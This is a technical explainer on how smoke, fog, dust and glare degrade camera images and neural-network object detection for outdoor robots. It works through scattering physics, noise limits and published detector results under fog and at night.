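# Reliability of robot vision in smoke, fog and thermal imagery

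## How smoke, fog and glare change what a camera records

Outdoor robots use cameras and neural networks to find objects and to tell passable ground from obstacles. Most of these networks were trained on clear, well-lit images. Smoke, fog, dust and glare alter an image by removing some of the light that comes from an object or by adding light that doesn't come from it, and often they do both. Physical models describe these effects well for even fog in daylight, but much less well for forest fire smoke.

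Which mistakes matter most depends on the robot's job. A forestry machine that fells or carries timber must detect people beside trunks, as well as stumps and ditches in its path. A farm robot has to detect people and animals, often through dust thrown up by its own wheels. A search robot must find casualties who may be half hidden, and a false alarm does far less harm than a miss. *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response* (Hossain, 2026) reports that US federal agencies use drones to map fires, find hotspots and ignite burns, while researchers test robots on rough terrain. A wildfire drone must keep track of the fire's edge and detect treetops in its flight path.

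### Finding objects and scoring the result

In object detection, a network marks each object with a box, a class such as "person" and a confidence score. Semantic segmentation is finer-grained because the network gives every pixel, or every point of a 3D scan, a class such as trunk, ground or person.

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. If 20 people appear in a set of pictures and the detector marks 15 of them, its recall is 75%. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision, because the detector then also reports lower-confidence detections.

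A predicted box counts as correct or incorrect depending on its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover. A box of the correct size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width scores 0.5, because the overlap is two-thirds of a box and the total area is four-thirds. IoU also works for irregular outlines. *Thermal RGB Fusion for Micro-UAV Wildfire Perimeter Tracking with Minimal Comms* (2025), a design for small drones that follow a fire's edge, proposes using it to score the traced boundary.

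Mean average precision (mAP) summarizes a detector's performance in one number. For each class, researchers lower the confidence threshold step by step, record precision and recall at each step, and average the precision over the full range of recall. mAP is the mean of these averages across classes. The variant mAP50 counts a predicted box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. mAP is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to safety, because a robot runs at a single confidence threshold and because good scores on trees and vehicles can hide poor recall of people.

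All these scores can fall when a network is given data unlike its training data, a difference called domain shift. Fog, for example, leaves a person's shape unchanged but fades the edges and colours that the network learned to rely on, so detectors miss objects.

### Direct light and airlight

The standard description of a foggy picture goes back to Koschmieder's work in the 1920s. For each pixel,

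I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

I is the brightness that the camera records, and J is the brightness it would have recorded in clear air. The transmittance t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. It depends on the distance d and on the extinction coefficient β, the rate per metre at which the medium removes light from a beam by scattering and absorption. The product βd is the optical depth. A is the brightness of the fog at the horizon, where no direct light reaches the camera. The first term is the object's light after these losses. The second term is airlight, which is light that particles between the camera and the scene scatter into the lens. Airlight increases with distance as the direct light decreases.

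Narasimhan and Nayar (2000), in *Chromatic Framework for Vision in Bad Weather*, tested whether the colours of one scene point under different fog densities lie on a single plane in red-green-blue space, as this description implies. They photographed one scene in three fog conditions and another in three haze conditions. The measured colours deviated from the fitted planes by an average of 0.25 degrees in fog and 0.31 degrees in haze. The model is therefore good for uniform, natural fog and haze in daylight.

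Meteorologists express the density of fog as the meteorological optical range, the distance over which a beam falls to 5% of its strength. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, this range is about 3/β. *Light Transmission in Fog* (2019) cites the World Meteorological Organization's definition, under which water droplets in the air count as fog once the range drops below one kilometre.

If β is 0.03 per metre, the optical range is about 100 m. The camera receives 74% of the direct light from an object 10 m away and 30% from one 40 m away. The example in the table is a dark trunk (brightness 40 on a scale of 0 to 255) in front of paler ground (100), with the horizon at 220. These brightness values are illustrative.

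| Distance | Direct light kept | Trunk | Ground | Difference | Difference relative to ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 40 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 10 m | 74% | 87 | 131 | 44 | 34% |
| 40 m | 30% | 166 | 184 | 18 | 10% |
| 100 m | 5% | 211 | 214 | 3 | 1.4% |

Airlight, the light that smoke or fog scatters into the camera, brightens the image. It adds the same amount to the trunk and the ground, so it doesn't change the difference in brightness between them. Attenuation multiplies that difference by t, the fraction of the scene's light that reaches the camera. Together, airlight and attenuation reduce relative contrast, which edges depend on.

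The camera records a brightness of 166 for the trunk at 40 m. It would record the same value for a much paler object, with J of about 147, at 10 m, so a single pixel is not enough to tell them apart. In *Conditions for well-posed color recovery in scattering media*, Solomatov and Akkaynak (2026) make the general point that recovering colour through a scattering medium is ill-posed, because several scenes can produce the same picture, and that it needs extra conditions to have one answer.

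### Why brightening the picture does not bring the object back

If software knew A and t exactly and the image had no noise, it could recover J in full by subtracting the airlight and dividing by t. In a real image, the division also amplifies noise. *Haze Removal via Regional Saturation-Value Translation and Soft Segmentation* (2024) gives an example for t = 0.1, a value that dehazing programs commonly assign to bright and distant regions: a gap of 10 brightness levels between pixel and airlight becomes a gap of 100 in the restored picture. A random error of one level likewise becomes an error of ten. In the 100 m fog above, t falls to 0.1 at about 77 m.

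Airlight increases the random error in a pixel's value. Photons arrive at random, so the number a pixel counts fluctuates. In *Recovery Limits in Pointwise Degradation*, Treibitz and Schechner model the variance of the noise as a constant from the electronics plus a term proportional to all the light that falls on the pixel, including airlight. Software can subtract the average airlight but not its fluctuations.

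Their formula can be applied to an object that differs from its background by a quarter of the camera's brightness range, using the values they measured for a Nikon D100 at ISO 200. With half the brightness difference as the signal, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 24 in clear air. In the 100 m fog, it drops to 5.5 at 40 m and to 0.8 at 100 m. If the fog only dimmed the object and added no airlight, the ratio at 100 m would still be about 4. Noise in the airlight, which never touched the object, cuts the ratio by a further factor of about five.

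Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces noise but also blurs detail, so it helps large objects more than small ones. According to Treibitz and Schechner, a feature m pixels wide can be recovered only if the signal-to-noise ratio in the raw picture is at least R·sin(π/2m), where R is the ratio needed after averaging. They use R = 2 for a success rate of about 95%. With a raw ratio of 0.8, a feature has to span about four pixels. At the more sensitive ISO 800 setting, which amplifies noise along with light, the raw ratio at 100 metres falls to 0.25 and the feature has to span about 12 pixels. A person's outline might therefore still be visible when a hand or helmet is not.

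A field test by Treibitz and Schechner fits the theory. They photographed a village 18 km away through haze with an optical depth of 3, the same optical depth as for an object at 100 m in the example. With a 300 mm lens and contrast enhancement, houses about 10 m across stood out. They were not visible with a 90 mm lens, although the pixels were fine enough to resolve objects of 1.6 m. The formula predicted a smallest visible size of 3 to 8 m for the long lens, depending on the colour channel, and 16 to 39 m for the short one.

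The proof covers only linear averaging. Treibitz and Schechner hypothesize that more sophisticated filters would do only somewhat better. A neural network can also fill gaps with what its training data make likely, but the result is a guess about the scene. Jain, Jong and colleagues (2025), whose *SmokeSeer* method removes smoke from drone video, warn that restoration methods of this kind are prone to hallucination.

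### Particle size and wavelength

The same cloud can block one sensor and barely affect another, depending mostly on the size of its particles relative to the wavelength the sensor detects. Physicists express this relative size as the size parameter x = πD/λ, where D is the particle's diameter and λ is the wavelength.

A particle much smaller than the wavelength scatters light weakly, and the scattering falls with the fourth power of the wavelength, so doubling the wavelength reduces it to one-sixteenth. Scattering is most efficient when the particle and the wavelength are similar in size. For visible light, that means particles of roughly 0.1 to 1 micrometre (µm), according to the US National Park Service primer *Introduction to Visibility* (Malm, 1983). A particle much larger than the wavelength removes about twice as much light as its cross-section intercepts, and the amount depends little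 on the exact wavelength.

Smoke, fog and dust particles differ greatly in size. Lu, Bhattarai and colleagues (2025), in *Particle size distributions of wildfire aerosols in the western USA*, found that wildfire smoke particles in Reno, Nevada, were most often about 0.21 µm across. The fires were 24 to 700 km away, so this figure describes smoke that had travelled, and the instrument measured only particles from 0.025 to 0.4 µm. Smoke particles tend to grow as they drift downwind, but smoke beside the flames also carries much larger flakes of ash, so a robot at the fire line meets a wider range of sizes. Fog droplets are far bigger than the smoke particles measured in Reno. *Light Transmission in Fog* gives typical diameters of 1 to 10 µm for fog that forms overnight in valleys and 10 to 20 µm for fog that drifts in from the sea. Dust particles are mostly larger than 2 µm, and grains from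 a dry track can measure tens of micrometres.

For comparison, visible light has wavelengths of about 0.38 to 0.7 µm. LiDAR sensors, which measure distance by timing reflected laser light, use 0.905 or 1.55 µm. Thermal cameras detect wavelengths of about 8 to 14 µm, and radar uses around 4 mm. The table gives x for representative pairs.

| Particle and diameter | Green light, 0.55 µm | Laser, 0.905 µm | Laser, 1.55 µm | Thermal, 10 µm | Radar, 3.9 mm |
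|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted smoke, 0.21 µm | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.0002 |
| Valley fog, 5 µm | 29 | 17 | 10 | 1.6 | 0.004 |
| Sea fog, 15 µm | 86 | 52 | 30 | 4.7 | 0.01 |
| Coarse dust, 30 µm | 171 | 104 | 61 | 9.4 | 0.02 |

Smoke particles are close to the size that scatters visible light most, but they are much smaller than the wavelengths a thermal camera records. Jain and colleagues calculated that smoke scatters a negligible amount of light at 8 to 14 µm, and their thermal drone images show ground structure that smoke hides in the colour images. Close to the flames, however, smoke is hot enough to glow in the thermal band.

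A thermal camera that sees through smoke may do much worse in fog, because fog droplets are about as large as thermal wavelengths. A longer laser wavelength does not help either. The fog study compared extinction across wavelengths in a 31 m test hall, using artificial fog with optical ranges of 15 to 175 m. Extinction at 0.905 and 1.55 µm differed by less than 10%, and in the densest fog it was up to 1.5 times as high for near-infrared light as for visible light. Only radar has a wavelength much larger than every particle in the table.

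### Patchy smoke, repeated scattering and the robot's own lamps

The simple formula assumes that the medium is uniform and affects all colours alike. *Haze Visibility Enhancement* (2016), a survey of dehazing methods, justifies the second assumption on the grounds that the particles are larger than the wavelength of light. This is true of fog, but smoke particles of 0.21 µm are smaller than any visible wavelength. Smoke should therefore remove more blue light than red, so using the same β for all three colour channels is wrong.

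Unevenness is the bigger problem. Smoke comes in moving plumes, so βd must be replaced by the sum of β along the line of sight. If the air is clear except for one plume 5 m thick with β = 0.3 per metre, the optical depth is 1.5 and 22% of the direct light gets through. In the even 100 m fog, the same fraction would get through from an object 50 m away. Software that infers distance from haziness would therefore place a person standing 10 m away, just behind the plume, at 50 m. Jain and colleagues attribute the model's poor fit to smoke to its assumption of a uniform, still medium.

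The airlight colour A is not constant either. Particles scatter light mostly forwards, so haze looks brighter towards the sun (National Research Council, *Protecting Visibility in National Parks and Wilderness Areas*, 1993). Under a forest canopy, one picture can contain both sunlit and shaded smoke. Engineers still use the model for smoke because a rough estimate of the transmittance t can be enough. *FIRE-LIVWO* (2026), a system that tracks a robot's position, applies the model to smoke and dust as an approximation. When the estimated transmittance falls too low, the system gives the camera less weight and relies on radar.

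In dense fog a photon often scatters several times, and some of the light that the formula counts as lost is scattered back towards the lens. *Light Transmission in Fog* cites earlier calculations in which single scattering alone gave an extinction up to about 1.5 times higher than the value with repeated scattering when the optical range was below 100 m. Above 300 m the two values agreed. Blur from repeated scattering does not seem to be the main limit, at least in haze, since the long lens in the village test still separated the houses at an optical depth of 3.

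At night, the robot uses its own lamp, so the light crosses the fog twice, once on the way to the object and once on the way back. With the lamp beside the camera in the 100 m fog, an object at 10 m returns 55% of the light it would return in clear air, compared with 74% when the light crosses the fog only once. At 40 m, the figures are 9% and 30%. The fog just in front of the lamp also scatters light straight into the lens.

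In *On the effectiveness of the Meteorological Optical Range for representing visibility*, Cassanelli, Cattini and Rovati (2026) measured how the angle of a lamp affects a camera's picture in fog. They filled a small chamber with fog, placed a camera 1 m from a black and white target, and moved a lamp in 5-degree steps from the camera's axis to 85 degrees away from it. When the meteorological optical range was about 2.4 m, a lamp on the axis spread a bright glow over the whole picture. At 45 degrees, the target only looked dimmer. At 85 degrees, the glow had almost gone, but the picture was dark because so little light reached the target. As the fog cleared, contrast recovered soonest with the lamp between 30 and 65 degrees.

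This is a reason to mount a work machine's lamps well away from the camera, but the distances in the experiment were so short that its numbers do not carry over directly. With a total light path of 2.1 m, the lamp angle stopped mattering once the optical range exceeded about 40 m. A machine that lights an object 10 m away has a light path of 20 m, so judging by optical depth alone, the angle would stop mattering only at an optical range of nearly 400 m.

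Optical range measures only how a beam weakens, so it misses some of fog's effects on a camera's picture. Birch, Woo and colleagues (2017), in *Image quality, meteorological optical range, and fog particulate number evaluation*, found a related mismatch in a 55 m fog chamber at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. After they stopped spraying in their first test, the picture's sharpness recovered quickly for about 300 seconds and then slowly, while the optical range rose at an almost constant rate. Two fogs with the same stated range may not give equally usable pictures.

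### Glare and deep shade

Glare can occur even when the air is free of particles. It has two causes, which often occur together. One is saturation. Each pixel can measure light only up to a limit, and anything brighter is recorded as the same maximum value. A person in front of a low sun can disappear into an area of identical white pixels, which no later processing can distinguish. Fog can also saturate pixels, which is why Narasimhan and Nayar distrust sky pixels in bad-weather pictures.

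The other cause is stray light inside the lens. *How to Train Neural Networks for Flare Removal* (2020) traces it to scattering by dust and scratches, and to reflections between glass surfaces. A lens with five elements has ten surfaces, which allow 45 different double reflections, and each can produce a ghost image. Scattered light can also spread into an even haze, or veiling glare, which *Automatic Flare Spot Artifact Detection and Removal in Photographs* (2021) describes as a drastic loss of contrast. A lamp or the sun can cause stray light even from slightly outside the field of view, according to *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025), a paper on spacecraft cameras. It adds that hoods and coatings weaken stray light but don't eliminate it.

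Veiling glare, like airlight, adds light and therefore noise, and Treibitz and Schechner treat both with the same equation. Fog has little effect on nearby objects, but glare can cover a person two metres away as easily as one forty metres away. The strength of glare also depends on the condition of the lens. According to *Flare7K* (2022), a collection of night-time flare images, wear and specks on the glass noticeably enlarge the glow around a lamp. That glow is brighter than its surroundings at night but usually dimmer in daylight. A harvester working after dark with a scratched, dusty lens therefore has both a larger glow and darker surroundings.

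Glare can also make a robot map obstacles that do not exist. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) tested a robot that builds its map from a depth camera, which records a distance for every pixel. With ordinary map-building, the robot completed all its runs at the lowest glare level and 28.6% at the highest. Its emergency stops rose from 0.12 to 6.84 per 10 m travelled because false readings appeared on the map as obstacles. When the system gave unreliable readings less weight, the share of runs completed at the highest glare level rose to 91.4%.

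Deep shade causes the opposite problem, too little light. The constant noise of the electronics, which hardly matters in a bright picture, becomes a large part of the total noise. For the Nikon D100 at ISO 800, the signal-to-noise ratio for two surfaces that differ in brightness by 20% is about 2.8 in a sunlit clearing at half the sensor's range. In shade forty times darker, in the same exposure, it is about 0.3, and by the averaging rule a detail there must be about ten pixels wide to stand out from the noise. These figures are only rough, because the noise formula is less exact in very low light and newer sensors are quieter than this one. A longer exposure would gather more light from the shade, but it would also saturate the sunlit gaps between the trees and smear the picture whenever the machine moves.

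## How camera models lose objects as visibility falls

Fog and smoke weaken the edges in an image, which an object detector needs to give an object a high confidence score. If the score falls below the robot's threshold, the software discards the detection and the robot loses the object. In published tests, detectors have lost between almost none and almost all of their accuracy. Much of that variation comes from how much fog lay between the camera and the object, and some comes from how the researchers averaged their accuracy results.

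### From a weak edge to a missing box

The first layer of a detection network consists of small filters that compute weighted differences between neighbouring pixels. In the earlier example of a dark trunk in fog with 100 m visibility, the trunk and the ground differ by 60 brightness levels in clear air but by only 18 when seen through 40 m of the fog. A filter that responds to this edge therefore gives only 30% of its clear-air output. Later layers combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects, and many of their units pass a signal on only if it exceeds a level fixed during training. Some weak edges therefore contribute nothing to the next layer, so the pattern in the deeper layers is incomplete as well as faint.

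Hsu and Jian (2026), in *FireDesmoke*, measured this effect in real fire smoke. They filmed fires of wood, grass and old clothing at a fire department's training ground, using fixed cameras so that they also had clear frames of the same view. They ran the smoky and clear frames through DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision network that represents each patch of a picture as a list of numbers, called features. They then compared the features using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. At the network's deepest layer, the similarity was 0.98 in the clear parts of the picture and 0.54 in dense smoke, where less than a fifth of the scene's light got through. The smoke therefore mainly affected the features of the patches it covered. DINOv3 isn't a detector, so these figures don't measure the share of objects a detector would lose.

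The last layers turn the features into a confidence score, usually with the logistic function

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)),

where z is the total evidence for an object. For empty background z is well below zero, because most of any picture contains no object. Suppose that z = −4 + 6s, where s is the strength of the object's features compared with clear air. (The numbers are invented.) At full strength the score is 0.88. It falls to 0.55 at s = 0.7, to 0.27 at s = 0.5 and to 0.17 at s = 0.4. With a threshold of 0.25, the detector still marks the object when half the evidence is gone, and a little more fog removes the box altogether. A small change in visibility can therefore make a large difference to recall.

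*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) includes an example of one video frame with artificial fog added at ten levels. The detector found the drone at the two lightest levels, with falling confidence, and missed it from the third level on.

Downstream software receives no record of a box that the detector discards. *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (2026) describes a drone that takes hand signals from people on the ground. If the detector returns no box, the program displays "No person detected", whether the forest is empty or fog hides someone in it.

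Lowering the threshold brings some faint objects back, but it doesn't help all objects equally. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) set the thresholds of two small detectors so that they would raise an alarm for at least 95% of pictures with fire or smoke. Both did so for more than 99% of pictures with fire and smoke together, but for only 91.8% and 91.4% of those with smoke alone. They still met the overall target because their higher rate on the easy pictures offset their lower rate on the faint ones.

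### False objects and wrong labels

Missing a person is the most dangerous error for most work machines, but poor visibility can also cause a detector to draw boxes where there is nothing or assign the wrong class. The highest-scoring false alarms in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds* included clouds over mountains and a forest in fog, which the detector mistook for smoke or fire. A wildfire drone with such a detector could report false fires in mist.

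A wrong label means that the box is in the right place but the class is wrong. In mAP, this counts as two errors, a miss for the true class and a false box for the predicted one. The consequences for the robot depend on which classes it confuses. A harvester that labels a person as a stump may still steer round the obstacle, but it won't keep the distance that a person needs. Wrong labels are fairly common even without fog. *FireRescue* (2025), which uses drone pictures of real rescue scenes, shows a standard YOLOv12n detector labelling ordinary vehicles as fire trucks when several vehicles are present.

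A designer can sometimes choose which wrong label a system gives. The hand-signal drone turns left or right when a person points, but only if it also detects the other arm. If fog hides that arm, the program misclassifies the gesture as neutral and the drone hovers, which is probably the safest mistake available.

In semantic segmentation, most missed objects appear as wrong labels. The network assigns a class to every pixel, even when all the scores are low. When fog obscures a person, the person's pixels get whichever class now scores highest, perhaps ground or vegetation, which leaves no gap in the map to show that an object was missed.

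Segmentation of smoke plumes is fairly accurate. In *AusSmoke meets MultiNatSmoke* (2026), the best of several networks reached an IoU of 73% and a recall of 84%, and every network did better on large plumes than on small ones. These figures measure how well a network outlines smoke, not how well it labels the ground behind it. A robot could use the outlines to flag unreliable parts of its image, but a recall of 84% leaves about one smoky pixel in six marked as clear.

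### Why small and distant objects go first

Distance makes an object harder to detect by lowering its contrast and shrinking it in the picture. Doubling the distance squares the fraction of direct light that reaches the camera. In the 100 m fog, that fraction is 30% for a person at 40 m and 9% for a person at 80 m. Doubling the distance also cuts the area the person covers in the picture to a quarter, which leaves the network fewer pixels over which to average out noise.

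Most detectors then shrink the picture before they process it. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a person 1.7 m tall is about 71 pixels tall at 40 m and 35 pixels tall at 80 m. If the software reduces the picture to a width of 640 pixels, as many YOLO detectors do, these heights become 24 and 12 pixels. The finest grid that YOLOv11 uses for its features has one cell for every 8 × 8 pixels, so the person at 80 m is one and a half cells tall and less than half a cell wide. Once fog has removed nine-tenths of the contrast, an area that small contains little information for detecting the person.

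The hand-signal study also tested an unmodified YOLOv11 in simulated fog, including in a simulated forest. The detector's confidence was zero in most tests at medium and long range. The scenes used computer-drawn trees and an unclothed human model, so the specific distances at which it failed probably don't carry over to a real forest.

### Fog and night on the road

The clearest comparison of detectors in real bad weather comes from research on road vehicles. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime pictures from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. They tested them on clear pictures from the same collection and then, without retraining, on fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another collection, ACDC. Three of the detectors belong to the YOLO family, which predicts the boxes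 around all objects in a single pass. The other two are Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which uses a transformer, a network that relates all parts of a picture to one another.

The table gives the loss in mAP50 compared with clear weather, first averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people, and then for people alone.

| Detector | Fog, all classes | Night, all classes | Fog, people | Night, people |
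|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0% | 57.5% | 13.0% | 41.5% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.2% | 52.8% | 10.4% | 35.2% |
| YOLO11m | 0% | 53.6% | 10.2% | 34.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 50.4% | 9.3% | 36.9% |
| DETR | 3.0% | 62.9% | 11.4% | 49.1% |

Average losses understate the effect of fog and overstate the effect of night. On average, fog causes little or no loss and night causes the largest, with rain (19 to 35%) and snow (16 to 24%) in between.

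In fog, every detector's score for people fell by 9 to 13%. The drop hardly shows in the average because all four classes count equally, however few objects each contains. The foggy pictures contain 2,134 cars, 401 trucks, 238 people and 23 buses, so finding one more or one fewer bus changes the recall for buses by more than four percentage points. YOLOv8m lost about 0.065 in mAP50 for people and 0.006 for cars, yet its average barely moved, so buses and trucks together must have gained about 0.067. This gain is not evidence that fog makes buses easier to find, because the clear and foggy pictures come from different collections and show different streets. The clear pictures have about 11 cars each and the foggy ones about 4, and objects may be easier to detect on emptier streets.

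Mahin and colleagues record any improvement as a loss of zero, so their loss figures don't show gains. YOLO11m, for example, scored slightly higher in fog (0.688) than in clear weather (0.682).

At night, by contrast, the rare classes raise the average loss. The night pictures contain 57 buses and 22 trucks, and YOLOv8m lost 77% of its score for buses and 87% for trucks. For cars and people alone, its average loss works out at about 28% at night, roughly half the figure for all classes, and about 5% in fog.

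Scarcity also directly lowers precision for trucks. In clear weather, 43% of the boxes that Faster R-CNN labelled as trucks were correct, but at night only 7% were, because there were hardly any trucks to find. The published precision and recall imply that the detector actually drew fewer false truck boxes at night, about 24 per 100 pictures compared with 46 in clear weather. Recall is the safer guide here. It fell from 56% to 41%, although the night figure is based on only 22 trucks, of which the detector found 9.

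For a robot working around people, recall for people matters most. Faster R-CNN's was poor even in clear weather, when it found 59% of them, and it fell to 53% in fog and 39% at night. Many of the people it missed were presumably far away or partly hidden. Judging the safety of a forestry machine requires knowing how many people it misses within its stopping distance, which can't be worked out from an average over all distances.

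### When confidence scores remain accurate but people go missing

If a detector's confidence fell in step with its accuracy, a robot could at least tell when to slow down. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how well the two agree. Researchers sort the detector's boxes into bins by confidence, and in each bin compare the average confidence with the share of boxes that are correct. The ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of boxes in it:

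ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

n_b is the number of boxes in bin b, and N is the total. If a bin holds 100 boxes with an average confidence of 0.8 and 60 of them are correct, its gap is 0.2. A perfectly calibrated detector has an ECE of 0.

The three YOLO detectors had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.016 to 0.021 in clear weather and did slightly better in fog (0.013 to 0.019) and at night (about 0.014). Faster R-CNN was much worse, at 0.20 in clear weather, 0.24 in fog and 0.28 in rain. DETR went from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.53 in fog and 0.58 at night, so its confidence scores were of little use in any of these conditions.

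Mahin and colleagues read the YOLO results as a sign of reliable confidence under changing conditions, but that is true only of the boxes the detectors drew. In the ECE formula, N is the number of detections, so people the detector missed are not counted. If 100 people stand in a foggy clearing and the detector draws ten boxes, each with a confidence of 0.9, and nine are correct, its ECE is zero but its recall is 9%. ECE also gives more weight to confidence levels with more boxes, so a large number of low-confidence boxes, nearly all of them wrong, can keep it low even when the few high-confidence boxes are often wrong.

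At night, the YOLO detectors' scores for detecting people fell by 35 to 42%, even though their expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.02. A robot that monitors only the confidence of its detections would get no warning of this drop, so it needs a separate measure of visibility.

### Ten levels of artificial fog

Levy Birkental and colleagues tested a detector under far harsher conditions. They trained a YOLOv5m detector on clear colour frames from Anti-UAV300, a set of videos in which a camera on the ground follows drones. They then used the standard fog formula to add fog to the test frames at ten levels of β, from 0.05 to 0.14. The scene and the true boxes were the same at every level, so only the fog could explain a change in the score. They trained a second model on an even mix of clear and artificially foggy frames, and trained each model three times to check that the results didn't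 depend on chance.

The table shows seven of the eleven conditions. The β values have no physical unit here because the formula used an invented distance, so the second column gives the optical depth at the centre of the picture, calculated from that formula.

| β | Optical depth at centre | Recall, clear-trained | mAP50, clear-trained | Recall, retrained | mAP50, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
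| No fog | 0 | 92% | 0.956 | 90% | 0.938 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 75% | 0.819 | 86% | 0.915 |
| 0.07 | 3.1 | 38% | 0.503 | 82% | 0.882 |
| 0.09 | 3.9 | 19% | 0.229 | 76% | 0.829 |
| 0.10 | 4.4 | 8% | 0.155 | 71% | 0.780 |
| 0.12 | 5.3 | 3% | 0.082 | 54% | 0.566 |
| 0.14 | 6.1 | 1% | 0.048 | 25% | 0.237 |

Most of the drop in the clear-trained model's recall came at the lighter fog levels. Recall halved between the lightest fog and the third level, and by β = 0.10 the model found one drone in twelve. A test with only clear air and thick fog would not have shown this steep early drop, which is the most relevant part for a robot.

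The remaining boxes were still in the right place, with an average IoU near 0.75 at all ten fog levels. Levy Birkental and colleagues conclude from this that fog suppresses detections without displacing them. The average includes only boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, so it would miss any that drifted further, which weakens the evidence a little. Still, large displacements are unlikely because the average didn't change across the fog levels.

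False boxes also became more common. In clear air 97% of the clear-trained model's boxes were correct, compared with 73% at β = 0.07 and 34% at β = 0.08. The published figures imply about 3 false boxes for every 100 drones in clear air, 14 at β = 0.07 and 71 at β = 0.08. In the thickest fog the number fell to about 11, because the detector drew hardly any boxes.

The lightest fog affected small drones more than large ones, cutting the score by 52% for drones less than 50 pixels across and by 24% for those of 90 pixels or more. In the thickest fog, the score had fallen by at least 96% for all sizes, and slightly less for small drones than for the rest. Levy Birkental and colleagues had predicted a greater loss for small drones throughout, and they call the result inconclusive. The difference in the lightest fog is probably more useful, because in the thickest fog there was almost no score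 left to compare. It may also understate the effect of real fog, which hides distant objects more. Drones that look small in an image are usually distant, but the artificial fog took no account of distance.

The retrained model did better at every fog level. Its mAP50 rose most at β = 0.10, from 0.155 to 0.780. In clear air it lost 9.1% on a stricter version of mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, but only about 2% on mAP50, and recall fell from 92% to 90%. The main effect in clear air was therefore that boxes fitted less tightly, and the model missed few additional drones. That would be a small loss for a robot that has to stop for people.

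### What the artificial fog leaves out

It is much less certain that the gain would hold in real fog. The videos contain no distances, so the researchers assigned depth with a formula that makes it greatest at the centre of the picture and reduces it towards the edges. At 1,920 × 1,080, the depth reaches zero just before the corners, so the corners have no fog. Levy Birkental and colleagues checked this pattern against the size of the drones and found that it explained less than 1% of the variation. They therefore describe it as a repeatable way to degrade pictures and do not claim that it represents depth. They also note that the operators kept the drones near the centre, where the artificial fog was thickest.

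The test used the same ten levels and the same pattern as the retraining. Some of the retrained model's gain may therefore come from learning that pattern, and measuring how much would require a test in real fog.

The formula also understates noise. It multiplies the clear picture by t, which reduces the camera's noise along with the scene's contrast, and then adds airlight that has no noise. In real fog the airlight adds noise too, as Treibitz and Schechner's model describes. At β = 0.10, a drone at the centre that was 100 brightness levels darker than the sky in the clear picture differs from it by little more than one level in the foggy one. The retrained model still found 71% of all drones in such fog, though those further from the centre were easier to detect. With a real camera, noise would probably have hidden a difference of one level.

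At the thickest setting, only 0.2% of the scene's light remains at the centre, so even pure black and pure white differ by only about half a brightness level. Rounding to whole levels removes most of that difference, and no detector could recover the lost information. The last few steps of the collapse are therefore weak evidence about YOLOv5m itself.

The early steps are more informative, and a check with even fog supports them. Levy Birkental and colleagues repeated the test using the average depth of their pattern for the whole picture, which by their formula corresponds to optical depths of about 1.0 to 2.8. On the stricter mAP, the model trained on clear images scored 0.567 in clear air, 0.492 in the lightest even fog and 0.114 in the thickest. The two fog scores are 13% and 80% below the clear-air score. These figures come from a single training run, but they don't depend on the odd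 pattern.

### Why one detector fails where another copes

Mahin and colleagues found almost no average loss in fog, while Levy Birkental and colleagues found an almost total one. The results are compatible, mainly because the fog was so different. Over 20 m, fog with an optical range of 200 m has an optical depth of 0.3, so the camera still receives 74% of the direct light from a car at that distance. In the drone pictures, even the lightest fog setting left only 11% of the direct light at the centre. Mahin and colleagues sorted their pictures by type of weather and not by visibility, so the exact density of their fog is unknown, but nearby cars on a road can hardly have been seen through fog as thick as that in the drone pictures. In the uniform fog with an optical depth of 1.0, the drone detector lost 13% of its stricter score, close to the loss of about 10% that the road detectors had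 for people.

The background also affects detection. A drone is a small dark shape against plain sky, so once fog hides its outline, the detector has no other cues. A car has a road beneath it, other cars around it and often lights. Levy Birkental and colleagues offer this explanation for another discrepancy. WARLearn, a detector adapted to bad weather, kept a stable mAP50 over the same ten values of β with the same fog formula, but its test pictures showed everyday objects in busy scenes. In the forest, a person has plenty of surroundings, but trunks, branches and shadows resemble parts of a person, so they may confuse the detector as much as they help it.

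Results could be better or worse in real fog than in artificial fog. Real fog thickens with distance, adds noise and puts halos round lamps, all of which make detection harder than the formula predicts. But the nearby objects that a slow machine has to avoid mostly stay visible.

Optical depth gives a rough way to apply the drone result to other settings. In fog with 100 m visibility, optical depth reaches 1.0 at about 34 m and 2.8 at about 95 m. If a forest robot's detector had the same tolerance, it would lose little of its score at 34 m and most of it at 95 m. This is a guess at the scale of the problem, because the robot would be detecting people and trunks rather than drones, and it is not a sound basis for setting a speed limit.

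### Dust, smoke and glare

Farm dust impairs detectors in the same way, and its effect has been measured with a camera in real particles. A test chamber held a nearly uniform cloud of agricultural dust while four instruments measured how much it weakened a light beam. The exponential law from the standard fog model fitted the laser measurements up to an optical depth of 1.5, mostly to within 10%. As optical depth rose, the contrast of the camera's picture fell, mainly because of airlight. A YOLO detector's performance fell with the contrast, and beyond a critical optical depth its output was no longer reliable. Dust that settled on the camera's window reduced contrast further, and this loss remains after a machine leaves the cloud.

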